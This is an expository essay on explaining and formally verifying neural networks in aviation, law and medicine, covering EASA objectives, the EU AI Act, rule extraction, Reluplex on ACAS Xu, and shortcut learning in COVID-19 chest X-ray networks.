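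Suppose such an assistant recommends taking a sick passenger to airport B, although airport A is closer. A relevant explanation might be that the aim is to reach a hospital as soon as possible, that B is ten minutes further away but has an ambulance waiting, and that the weather report for A is 50 minutes old. The pilot can check each of these points, for example by requesting the current weather at A, but would have nothing to check if the assistant gave only a confidence score of 92%.

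The objective concerns what the pilot can do with the explanation, so including the suggested contents would not prove that the explanation is relevant. Good evidence would be a simulator trial in which some recommendations are wrong, perhaps because B has closed its runway. Pilots who see the explanations should reject more of the wrong recommendations than pilots who don't, without rejecting more of the right ones. EASA does not prescribe such a trial, so an applicant might offer much weaker evidence, such as a survey in which pilots said the explanations were clear.

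Objective 17, that the applicant should ensure the validity of each explanation, is harder to meet, and EASA suggests no way of doing so. Pilots might make excellent decisions using an explanation that misdescribes how the network chose B, which is the problem of faithfulness. A partial test would be to remove the ambulance from the input and see whether the assistant still recommends B. If it does, the explanation probably overstated the ambulance's importance, although, as with the three-input unit, an input can contribute to an answer without being decisive. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA more broadly for setting objectives without regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for achieving them.

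### Evidence other than explanation

EASA considers explainability impractical until there is confidence in the network's performance. That confidence comes from "learning assurance", in which the applicant has to show that the data are correct and representative, that the network performs adequately on data it has not seen, and that it is robust in all foreseeable conditions.

Even among the 19 objectives on explainability, eight concern confidence estimates, monitoring, recording, and warnings or procedures for unsafe conditions. For example, a network that learned to find runways in daylight should come with a monitor that detects dusk and alerts the pilot. This warning is useful, but it only shows that the network is outside its proper range and doesn't explain its answers. Another objective is to record enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident.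 On an aircraft, the memory that stores this data has to survive the crash.

Where engineers cannot open the "black box" far enough, EASA accepts what it calls safety risk mitigation. A monitor checks the network's output in real time and a conventional backup takes over if necessary, an arrangement close to the old safety bag. Mitigation can make up for gaps in explanation and learning assurance, but not for a missing safety assessment. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA says that an AI-based tool used by an approved organisation may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

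EASA's 2024 concept paper also excludes supervised networks, for now, from the two most critical classes of aircraft software, where a failure could contribute to a catastrophic or near-catastrophic event. Even a very good explanation would not be enough for approval there. In less critical roles, a monitor and a backup can compensate for a poor explanation. Proof that a network meets a stated requirement could justify lifting the exclusion, at least for networks small enough to permit such proof.

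### Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers many sectors, and its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The words "where applicable" leave open whether the system must have this ability.

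Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. Neither article specifies a method of explanation, a minimum fidelity or a test of the overseer's understanding. A developer might comply with a readable model, with attributions, or perhaps with a good manual and a training course.

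Article 86 gives a person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Explaining a system's role may also fall well short of explaining its output. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that a network's score was the main reason for refusing a loan without explaining why the score was low.

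These articles do not apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 brings the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation law, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to those requirements.

At the end of June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, in a section on remedies, but it also covers only high-risk systems.

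Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the amendment removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules and gave the European Commission until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into machinery law. They imagine a forklift truck whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker. The driver gets no warning, and nobody has a record that would help to establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The most urgent need here is a log of the sensor readings. Engineers could run those readings through the network again to check whether it had received a usable image of the worker, before anyone tried to explain its internal computation.

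### A refused phone contract

EU data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", as SCL reports in *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

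The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. It does not have to hand over the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not be an adequate explanation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the result.

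Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gives CK a score of 0.38 and the operator requires 0.40. The records include one late payment, and without it the score would be 0.45. Once CK knows this, CK can check whether the payment was late and challenge the decision if it wasn't. The company can find the effect on the score by running the network with and without the payment, which doesn't require access to the weights. An explanation that takes so little computation may be enough for this purpose.

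It does let the company choose what to disclose. If a different postcode would also have raised the score to 0.45, mentioning only the late payment would hide the factor that CK might have most reason to contest. A company that wants to withhold details as trade secrets must submit them to a court or supervisory authority for assessment (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, 2025), so a court can learn more about the system than the customer does.

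### Can one explanation serve for approval, supervision and challenge?

A certifier needs evidence about every input the system may receive in its permitted conditions. CK's explanation covers one decision, and even a thousand such explanations would cover only a sample of those inputs. A pilot supervising a system needs an explanation of one output within seconds, but a certifier has months and can study far more detail.

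An explanation used to challenge a decision also needs different content from one used to get a system approved. A credit model may predict defaults very accurately while relying on a factor that the law forbids. An explanation that demonstrates its accuracy could help to get it approved but would not help a customer who complains of discrimination. EASA notes that an official accident investigation aims to prevent future accidents, not to establish individual responsibility, so its findings might leave out what an injured passenger would need in court.

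An interpretable model comes closest to giving everyone an explanation they can use. If a credit score consisted of three short rules, the regulator could read all of them, the clerk could see which one applied, and the customer could dispute it. With a large network, different people can share the evidence more easily than the explanation. A record of the inputs, the outputs and the version of the network lets an engineer look for bad patterns, an investigator replay an accident, and a company calculate what would have changed a decision. EASA also allows applicants to design explanations for pilots using the methods that explain a network to developers. But someone still has to select what each person needs and check that they can use it.

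### Paperwork without understanding

One objection to such rules is that applicants can satisfy many of them by producing documents. EASA's objectives include listing the people who need explanations, describing their needs and documenting the chosen methods. A company could do all this without understanding its network any better. Kurd and Kelly had a similar concern in 2003, and wanted safety arguments to rest on properties of the network itself rather than on routinely completed procedures. The cost of compliance makes the objection more serious. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the Digital Omnibus only postponed the problem.

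In its September 2026 paper, EASA advises authorities not to treat the themes of its framework as "separate checklists". It recommends asking applicants whether their evidence covers abnormal and borderline conditions, and whether the role they assign to people is realistic, since placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. *Explainable AI* (2026) makes a more positive case for explanation in certification, comparing it to inspecting a structure. Explanations can reveal whether a model relies on physically meaningful features or on accidental correlations, which its accuracy on past tests may not show. The paper concedes that a perfect model would not need this inspection.

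Engineers trust a method for finding cracks in metal because they have tried it on parts with known cracks. An authority that accepts an explanation as evidence should likewise ask whether the method finds known faults in other networks. Without such a test, the reply to the objection depends on how demanding the authority is. EASA's recording objective is the hardest to satisfy with paperwork alone, because an inspector can ask for the data and replay them. The relevance objective could be equally demanding if authorities insisted on simulator trials. The validity objective is the easiest to reduce to paperwork, since EASA has not suggested what evidence would meet it.

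## Verifying a network inside a larger system: aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers cannot verify a network by tracing each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, as they do with other aircraft software, because everything specific to the network's task is in its weights. *Verification and validation of neural networks* (Taylor, Darrah and Moats, 2003) describes testing on data similar to the training data as one of the few checks in use.

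Testing is not considered enough for the most critical software. Zhang and Li (2019) note in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* that the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods at its higher safety levels. These methods prove mathematically that a system meets its requirements. Engineers can apply them either to rules extracted from a network, as the 1995 argument suggests, or to the network itself.

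### Proving that a rule holds

An extracted rule helps with verification only if it is true of the network. *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1994) describes a way to prove this, called validity interval analysis. It gives every unit in the network an interval, the range within which the unit's output must lie.

To test the rule "if the inputs lie in this region, the answer is yes", the program assumes that the inputs lie in the region and the answer is no. It then narrows the interval of values each unit can take, working forwards from the units before it and backwards from the units after it. If an interval becomes empty, no input can break the rule.

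The three-input unit with weights 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1 shows both directions. It fires when the weighted sum exceeds 3.0, and this time its inputs can take any value from 0 to 1. A proof that it fires whenever A and B are both 1 starts by assuming that they are and that it doesn't fire. The sum would then have to be at least 3.9 and at most 3.0, which is impossible. If only A is known to be 1 and the unit doesn't fire, B and C can together add at most 1.0 to the sum, so B is at most 0.53 and C at most 0.48. In a larger network, these tighter limits would help narrow the intervals of earlier units.

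Thrun tried the method on a robot arm with five joints, which could hit the table it stood on. A network with five hidden units had learned from 8,192 examples to predict the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles. Thrun wanted rules that separated safe joint positions from those that would drive the tip into the table. The program started from a random position and widened the range of each angle as long as it could prove the rule. One rule, which covered 17.1% of all joint positions, was that the arm is safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5° and the third's is at most 27.3°.

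Covering the rest took far more rules. On average, the first 10 rules covered 30% of the positions, the first 100 covered 48%, and the first 10,000 covered 84%. The rules became very specific near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. That boundary is curved, so no finite number of rules of this kind could cover the whole space.

These proofs apply to the network, not the arm. If the network's estimate of the tip's height is a centimetre too high, a correctly proved rule can label a position safe when the arm would hit the table. Verifying the robot would require a separate argument that the network's outputs match the arm's geometry.

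Like Gallant's method, validity interval analysis can miss rules that hold, because it analyses one layer of weights at a time. Thrun remarked that "Neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that anyone would ever find a technique for turning arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules.

### Rules from a flight controller

About ten years after Thrun's work, researchers tried rule extraction on flight-tested software. NASA had tested a modified F-15 whose control system included two types of network. One had fixed weights, and the other kept learning in flight so the aircraft could adapt to problems such as a failed actuator. Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004), in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, trained networks of the adaptive type on data from an F-15 simulator and extracted rules from them.

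This type of network stores a set of reference points and matches each input to the nearest one. For each reference point, the extraction program collected the training examples that matched it and recorded the smallest and largest value of each variable. One of the resulting rules applies when speed is between Mach 0.739 and 0.774, altitude is between 20,271 and 21,234, and two other inputs are within their own ranges. The rule then gives a range for each output.

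Darrah and colleagues compared such rules with the project's requirements document, which sets the expected ranges of inputs and outputs. A rule that included an altitude of zero, for instance, might reveal a badly initialised network. This check is useful, but listing the stored reference points would probably reveal the same mistake.

Nothing proves that the rules hold between the training examples. Of the three rules that Darrah and colleagues print, one stops at an altitude of 20,264 and another starts at 20,271, and none covers an aircraft at 20,268, although the network would still produce an output there. On a standard set of flower measurements, the extracted rules agreed with the network in 82% of cases. Darrah and colleagues had not yet decided how to measure accuracy on the flight data. A later geometric version of the algorithm reached 100% agreement with one trained copy of the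 network. But a network that learns in flight keeps changing, so even rules that match it perfectly describe it only as it was when they were extracted.

Taylor and Darrah (2005), in *Rule extraction as a formal method for the verification and validation*, argued that rule extraction fits the basic definition of a formal method because it uses formal logic to put a network into a form that people can examine more completely. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) also lists traceability, hazard mitigation and operational verification among the uses of extracted rules. Engineers can run proof tools on the rules, but the resulting proof applies to the network only if the rules are shown to hold for it, which Thrun's method does and the first flight-control method doesn't.

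### Forty-five networks in place of a table

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that helps prevent mid-air collisions. ACAS Xu, a newer system for unmanned aircraft, advises them to turn left or right. Its developers worked out the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. The table's size raised concerns because certified aircraft hardware has little memory. Researchers therefore trained networks to replace the table, and a prototype set of 45 networks takes up less than 3 megabytes.

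Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine possibilities) determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network scores five possible outputs, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second.

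Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so a network could still give bad advice somewhere between the tested situations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) sought to rule out such failures for particular requirements by analysing the networks directly, without extracting rules.

The hidden units in these networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

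ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. A ReLU has two states, on and off, and once every state is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for such problems, can then quickly find a solution or show that there is none. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

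The Reluplex program searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the conditions of a requirement but produces a forbidden output. If it can show that none exists, the requirement holds for every input in the region. To avoid trying every combination of ReLU states, it treats the values entering and leaving a ReLU as separate quantities that may temporarily be inconsistent. It fixes these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same ReLU five times. It also keeps tightening the limits on each quantity, which can show that a ReLU has only one possible state. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

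They checked ten requirements. These are five of them, with the total running time:

| Requirement | Networks checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Holds for 41, undecided for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
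| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all | 8 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided | Timed out |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |

On eight simpler questions with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each, while the best of five existing general-purpose solvers answered three.

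The failure in the last row was a real fault. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct the fault by retraining. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, so finding it did not require Reluplex. However, no number of simulations could have established the properties that Reluplex proved.

The proven requirement about an approaching intruder applies only at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the two aircraft flying at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. They are then less than a second apart, and a turn of 3 degrees per second would hardly help. The proof shows that the network won't classify this situation as safe, but not that it warns early enough, which depends on its advice at greater distances and on how the aircraft responds. Katz and colleagues leave open whether following the advice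 prevents collisions, and suggest combining their method with an earlier analysis of the table-based controller that looked for regions where no collision can occur.

The proofs themselves also have a small gap. Reluplex rounds numbers to save time and checks that the accumulated error stays small, but Katz and colleagues say this does not strictly guarantee a correct result. They propose repeating the final steps in exact arithmetic or producing proofs that a separate program can check.

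### Bounds and cases

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show why a verifier sometimes has to split a problem into cases. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and the output is

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. Passing intervals forwards gives −1 to 1 for each difference, 0 to 1 for each ReLU, and 0 to 2 for y. The upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove the requirement, because y could reach 2 only if both ReLUs reached 1 together, which would require each input to be larger than the other.

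If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second ReLU outputs zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first ReLU outputs zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1, which is below the limit the requirement sets.

Splitting is not the only way to get there. Thrun's backward step would work too: if y were above 1.5, both ReLUs would have to be above 0.5, so each input would have to exceed the other by more than 0.5. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, describe another common technique, which replaces each ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Adding this bound for the two ReLUs gives

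y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel because the straight lines keep the relation between the two ReLUs that the intervals had lost. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true functions usually add up, so the bounds may again become too loose.

A verifier is sound if every requirement it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if it also always reaches an answer. Interval and straight-line bounds are sound but incomplete. When they fail to prove a requirement, engineers don't know whether the network violates it or the bounds are too loose. Splitting can in principle always resolve this, but each further split can double the number of cases.

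Verification time depends on the size of the input region as well as the size of the network. Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to single inputs could alter an ACAS Xu network's advice. For one input, they proved in 6 seconds that changes of up to 0.01 would not alter the advice, but they needed four hours to prove it for changes of up to 0.1.

### Why checking a rule is hard

Extracting rules first does not avoid this difficulty. People and programs can check a short list of rules much more easily than 300 ReLUs, but someone still has to show that the rules hold for the network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking this is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. The result covers ordinary if-then rules, M-of-N rules, and monotonicity rules, under which an output never falls when certain inputs rise.

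A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof. Here the proof is an input that breaks the rule, which can be checked by running the network. A "yes" answer may have no short proof, because it covers every possible input. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, so a method that was fast for every network and every rule would lead to fast methods for every other problem in co-NP. Nobody knows such a method, and the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

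Wurm proves the hardness by turning a famous logic puzzle into a rule about a network. The puzzle, called 3SAT, gives a list of clauses, such as "p or q or r" and "not p or not q or r", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The network has one input for each variable and works in three steps:

- For each variable it computes two numbers between 0 and 1, one for "true" and one for "false", in such a way that they are never both positive.
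- For each clause it adds the three numbers that the clause mentions and cuts the total off at 1.
- It adds up the clause values, subtracts one less than the number of clauses, and applies a ReLU.

The output is 1 if every clause has the value 1, and less than 1 otherwise. With p and q false and r true, both example clauses have the value 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. With all three variables false, the first clause has the value 0 and the output is 1 − 1 = 0.

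The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is less than 1" holds exactly when no choice of true and false solves the puzzle. So anyone who could always check such rules quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly, including puzzles with 50 variables and about 10¹⁵ possible choices.

This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks don't usually encode logic puzzles. Katz and colleagues proved a matching result about finding counterexamples, yet their program still checked networks with 300 ReLUs. In practice, engineers can't count on a verifier to finish, and checking a somewhat larger network or region can take far longer. The time-outs on ACAS Xu fit this pattern.

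Extracting rules from a network doesn't remove the need to verify the network itself. Suppose engineers extract rules for a collision-avoidance network, and the rules agree with it on 99.9% of 100,000 test encounters. They then prove that the rules never give "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close. The network could still do so in any of the 100 encounters where it disagreed with the rules, or in one that nobody tested. The proof applies to the network only if the engineers also check the rules against it. That is the same sort of task as checking the original requirement against the network, so it is usually simpler to check the requirement.

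Proved rules could save work if engineers had many requirements to check, because each further check would involve only the rules. But a large number of rules can cancel the saving, as Thrun's 10,000 rules for a very small network suggest.

Wurm also shows that a finite set of if-then and M-of-N rules that hold for a ReLU network cannot determine its exact output for every input, unless the network gives the same output everywhere. If the output varies, there is a small region where it varies and where each rule's condition holds either throughout or nowhere. One can build a second network that shuffles the outputs slightly within that region, using only values that already occur there. This second network computes a different function but obeys all the same rules.

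The proof depends on outputs that vary continuously, so it doesn't rule out a complete set of rules for a network that only chooses among a few categories. The rules in the theorem also can't relate the output to the input by a formula. The two-ReLU network computes the distance between x₁ and x₂. That description is short and complete, and it makes the bound of 1 obvious, but no finite list of the theorem's rules is equivalent to it.

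### When nobody can write the requirement

ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to direct verification. Its inputs are a few physical quantities, and engineers can define "directly ahead and approaching" in numbers. They also have a lookup table that gives the intended answer.

A network that recognises pedestrians takes pixels as inputs, and nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, a traffic sign or a signal. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard image in which turning a single pixel green changes a network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one. Engineers can require that a small change must not alter the answer without defining a traffic light, so a verifier can look for changes like this around a given image.

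That requirement, called local robustness, is much weaker than correctness. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. Proofs of robustness also cover only the neighbourhoods of particular images, so they give no assurance about a street scene that differs substantially from all of them.

Explanation may therefore be most useful before verification starts, as a source of requirements. Nobody had a reason to require that asthma never lower the predicted risk until someone had seen the asthma rule. Once the Pittsburgh researchers had seen it, they could have written that requirement, and a modern verifier might have been able to check it for every possible patient.

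Engineers may also need an explanation after a check fails. Reluplex showed that 35 ACAS Xu networks violated a requirement because they could give "clear of conflict" the worst score when the intruder was distant. Katz and colleagues later judged this acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, and in all 35 the previous advice was a turn. Deciding whether to change the networks or the requirement took some understanding of the networks' behaviour, but no extracted rules.

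Verification methods can produce explanations too. *Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) is a program that answers questions about a trained controller, such as "When do you move at low speed?" It divides the possible inputs into boxes, calculates the range of outputs for each box, and subdivides the boxes where the answer is unclear. It then describes the relevant boxes in words that the user has defined. In its formal mode, the answer covers every situation where the behaviour occurs, though it may also include some where it never does. Bayani and Mitsch found that the vast majority of explanation systems for machine learning gave no formal guarantee. They tried Fanoos on a controller that balances a double pendulum and on a model of computer processor use, both much simpler than a network that drives a car.

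### Larger networks

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It combines straight-line bounds with splitting, runs on graphics processors, and can handle image networks with millions of weights, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. Since 2022 the competition has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Verifiers have to determine whether changes to individual pixels can alter its answer.

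These numbers depend partly on how narrow the question is. When only a few pixels can change, most ReLUs keep the same state and need no splitting, so a verifier can handle a very large network. The same verifier might fail on a much smaller network if the question covered a wide range of inputs, as the ACAS Xu requirements do. Researchers are still extending the older Reluplex approach. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

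### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

Most verifiers treat the weights as arbitrary numbers. If people understood how a network computes its answer, they might prove the same properties with much less calculation. For example, the bound on the two-ReLU network is obvious once you know that the network computes a distance. Explanation would then help with verification in a way that extracted rules never quite did.

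Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the work grows very quickly as more numbers are added.

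The trained networks give much more weight to larger numbers in the list, then copy the number with the most weight to the output. A proof can use this mechanism to group the lists, for example by their largest, second-largest and last numbers, and calculate the worst case for each group. That makes at most 64³ (262,144) groups, instead of 16.8 million lists. If the researchers have misunderstood the mechanism, the proof is still valid but the guarantee is weak, such as an accuracy of at least 20% for a network that is nearly always right.

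Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations led to stronger guarantees. EASA's requirement for valid explanations doesn't include a way to measure faithfulness. These results suggest one, which is to rate an explanation higher if it supports a shorter proof of a stronger guarantee.

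The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation doesn't account for. It looks like random noise and has little effect on most inputs, but a short proof has to assume that it has the worst possible effect at every step. These worst cases add up, and in a larger network they could easily make the guarantee worthless. The guarantees are also about average accuracy. A network that is right on 99.9% of 16.8 million lists is still wrong on about 17,000, and a collision-avoidance system could not tolerate errors in its most dangerous encounters, however rare.

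In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the same test to networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. Their explanation led to a proof that ran about three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. Explanations from earlier studies of the same task gave no useful guarantee. For the remaining 55%, a weak guarantee could mean that the network works in some other way, or that the explanation is right but the proof is too crude to show it.

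## Predicting where a network will fail: COVID-19 chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained neural networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported excellent results. Networks built the same way did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. This drop in performance makes them a good test of the 1995 argument that an experienced user can predict where a network will fail by reading its rules.

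Andrews, Tickle and Diederich repeat that argument for medical readers in *A review of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. They also want users to be able to check that a network has "a clinically sound basis" for its decisions. The obvious alternative is to test the network on patients from another hospital.

### The arithmetic of a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans actually relied on the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing the face.

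Suppose a data set contains equal numbers of X-rays from people with and without COVID-19, and a text marker appears on 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. A network could ignore the lungs, call every marked image positive and call the rest negative. Its accuracy then depends entirely on where the marker appears:

| Where the images come from | Positives with marker | Negatives with marker | Accuracy |
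|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Hospital that never uses the marker | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Hospital that always uses it | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Hospital with the opposite habit | 10% | 90% | 10% |

Accuracy on a held-out test is 90%, because the test images come from the same source as the training images. At the hospital that never uses the marker, the network classifies every case as negative, so it misses every patient with COVID-19. If only 2% of the patients there have COVID-19, its accuracy is 98%, higher than on the held-out test, but its AUC is only 0.5.

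### Positives from one source, negatives from another

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated the COVID-19 networks. They combined four public collections of X-rays into two datasets. They designed Dataset I to resemble the data used for the published networks, and Dataset II to be closer to ideal, with all its images from one region of Spain.

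| Dataset | Source of negatives | Source of positives |
|---|---|---|
| I | ChestX-ray14: 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients at one American hospital | GitHub-COVID: 408 X-rays of 262 patients, from scientific publications and websites |
| II | PadChest: 96,270 X-rays of 63,939 patients at one hospital in Valencia | BIMCV-COVID-19+: 1,596 X-rays of 1,015 patients at several hospitals in the Valencia region |

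In both datasets, the positives and negatives come from different collections. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore predicts the disease, even one unrelated to medicine. In an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" and explains that it lets a network learn to recognise the dataset instead of the disease.

One such difference is the direction of the X-ray beam. In Dataset II, the beam passed from front to back in 58% of images in the positive collection but only 5% of those in the negative one. Labelling every front-to-back image positive and every other image negative would be right about 77% of the time, given equal numbers of images from the two collections. In Dataset I, front-to-back images are less common in the positive collection (26%) than in the negative one (40%), so the same rule would be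 right only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance.

DeGrave and colleagues trained a common type of image network on each dataset and tested it on both. Both AUCs were above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset. On the other dataset, they report that the AUC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half their advantage over guessing. They had expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts, but networks trained on it also did badly on the other dataset.

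A drop like this can have causes other than shortcuts. Excess complexity in the networks was probably not the cause, because simpler models had the same problem. The task might also have changed, because X-rays printed in scientific publications probably show obvious disease, while many of the Spanish patients counted as positive because of a laboratory test and may have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, but the drop remained. That left shortcuts as the best explanation before the researchers had looked inside a network or produced any attribution maps.

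### Markers, borders and shoulders

To find the shortcuts, the researchers used an attribution method called Expected Gradients. It compares an X-ray with many reference images, here the COVID-negative images from the training data. For each reference, it blends the two images and measures how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attribution of a pixel is the average, over many references and blends, of

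(pixel in the X-ray − same pixel in the reference) × (change in output per unit of brightness)

For the three-input unit's weighted sum, with a single reference of all "no", this is the same as multiplying each input by its weight. A pixel that has the same value in the X-ray and every reference gets zero.

The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the collections, and arrows that appeared only in the GitHub images. Some maps highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to assess COVID-19. On one positive X-ray, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

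The researchers also trained networks to alter images. One network changed negative X-rays to look positive, another did the reverse, and two more learned to distinguish altered images from real ones. Training also required that changing an image and then changing it back restore the original, which discouraged unnecessary alterations. The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as expected, but they often also had different side markers and borders. These changes show how the collections differ, but not which differences the diagnostic networks used. The diagnostic networks' predictions reliably switched on the altered images, so the alterations must have included most of what those networks relied on.

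The researchers found more direct evidence by editing X-rays by hand. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. The probability for the positive X-ray fell only from over 99.99% to about 99%, so the network still classified it as positive. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's probability as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's probability more.

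The maps had also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to be at the top edge of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulders of one negative X-ray to the top corners raised its predicted probability of COVID-19 from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120, but the prediction was still negative. These experiments confirm that the networks used the markers and shoulders, but don't show how many wrong diagnoses each feature caused.

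### What the explanation added to the external test

The external test revealed the failure first, and it took less time than training the image-altering networks. Training each diagnostic network took about five hours on a graphics processor, and running it on the other dataset would add little to that, whereas training each set of image-altering networks took about a week. However, an external test needs suitable images from elsewhere, which can be scarce when a disease is new.

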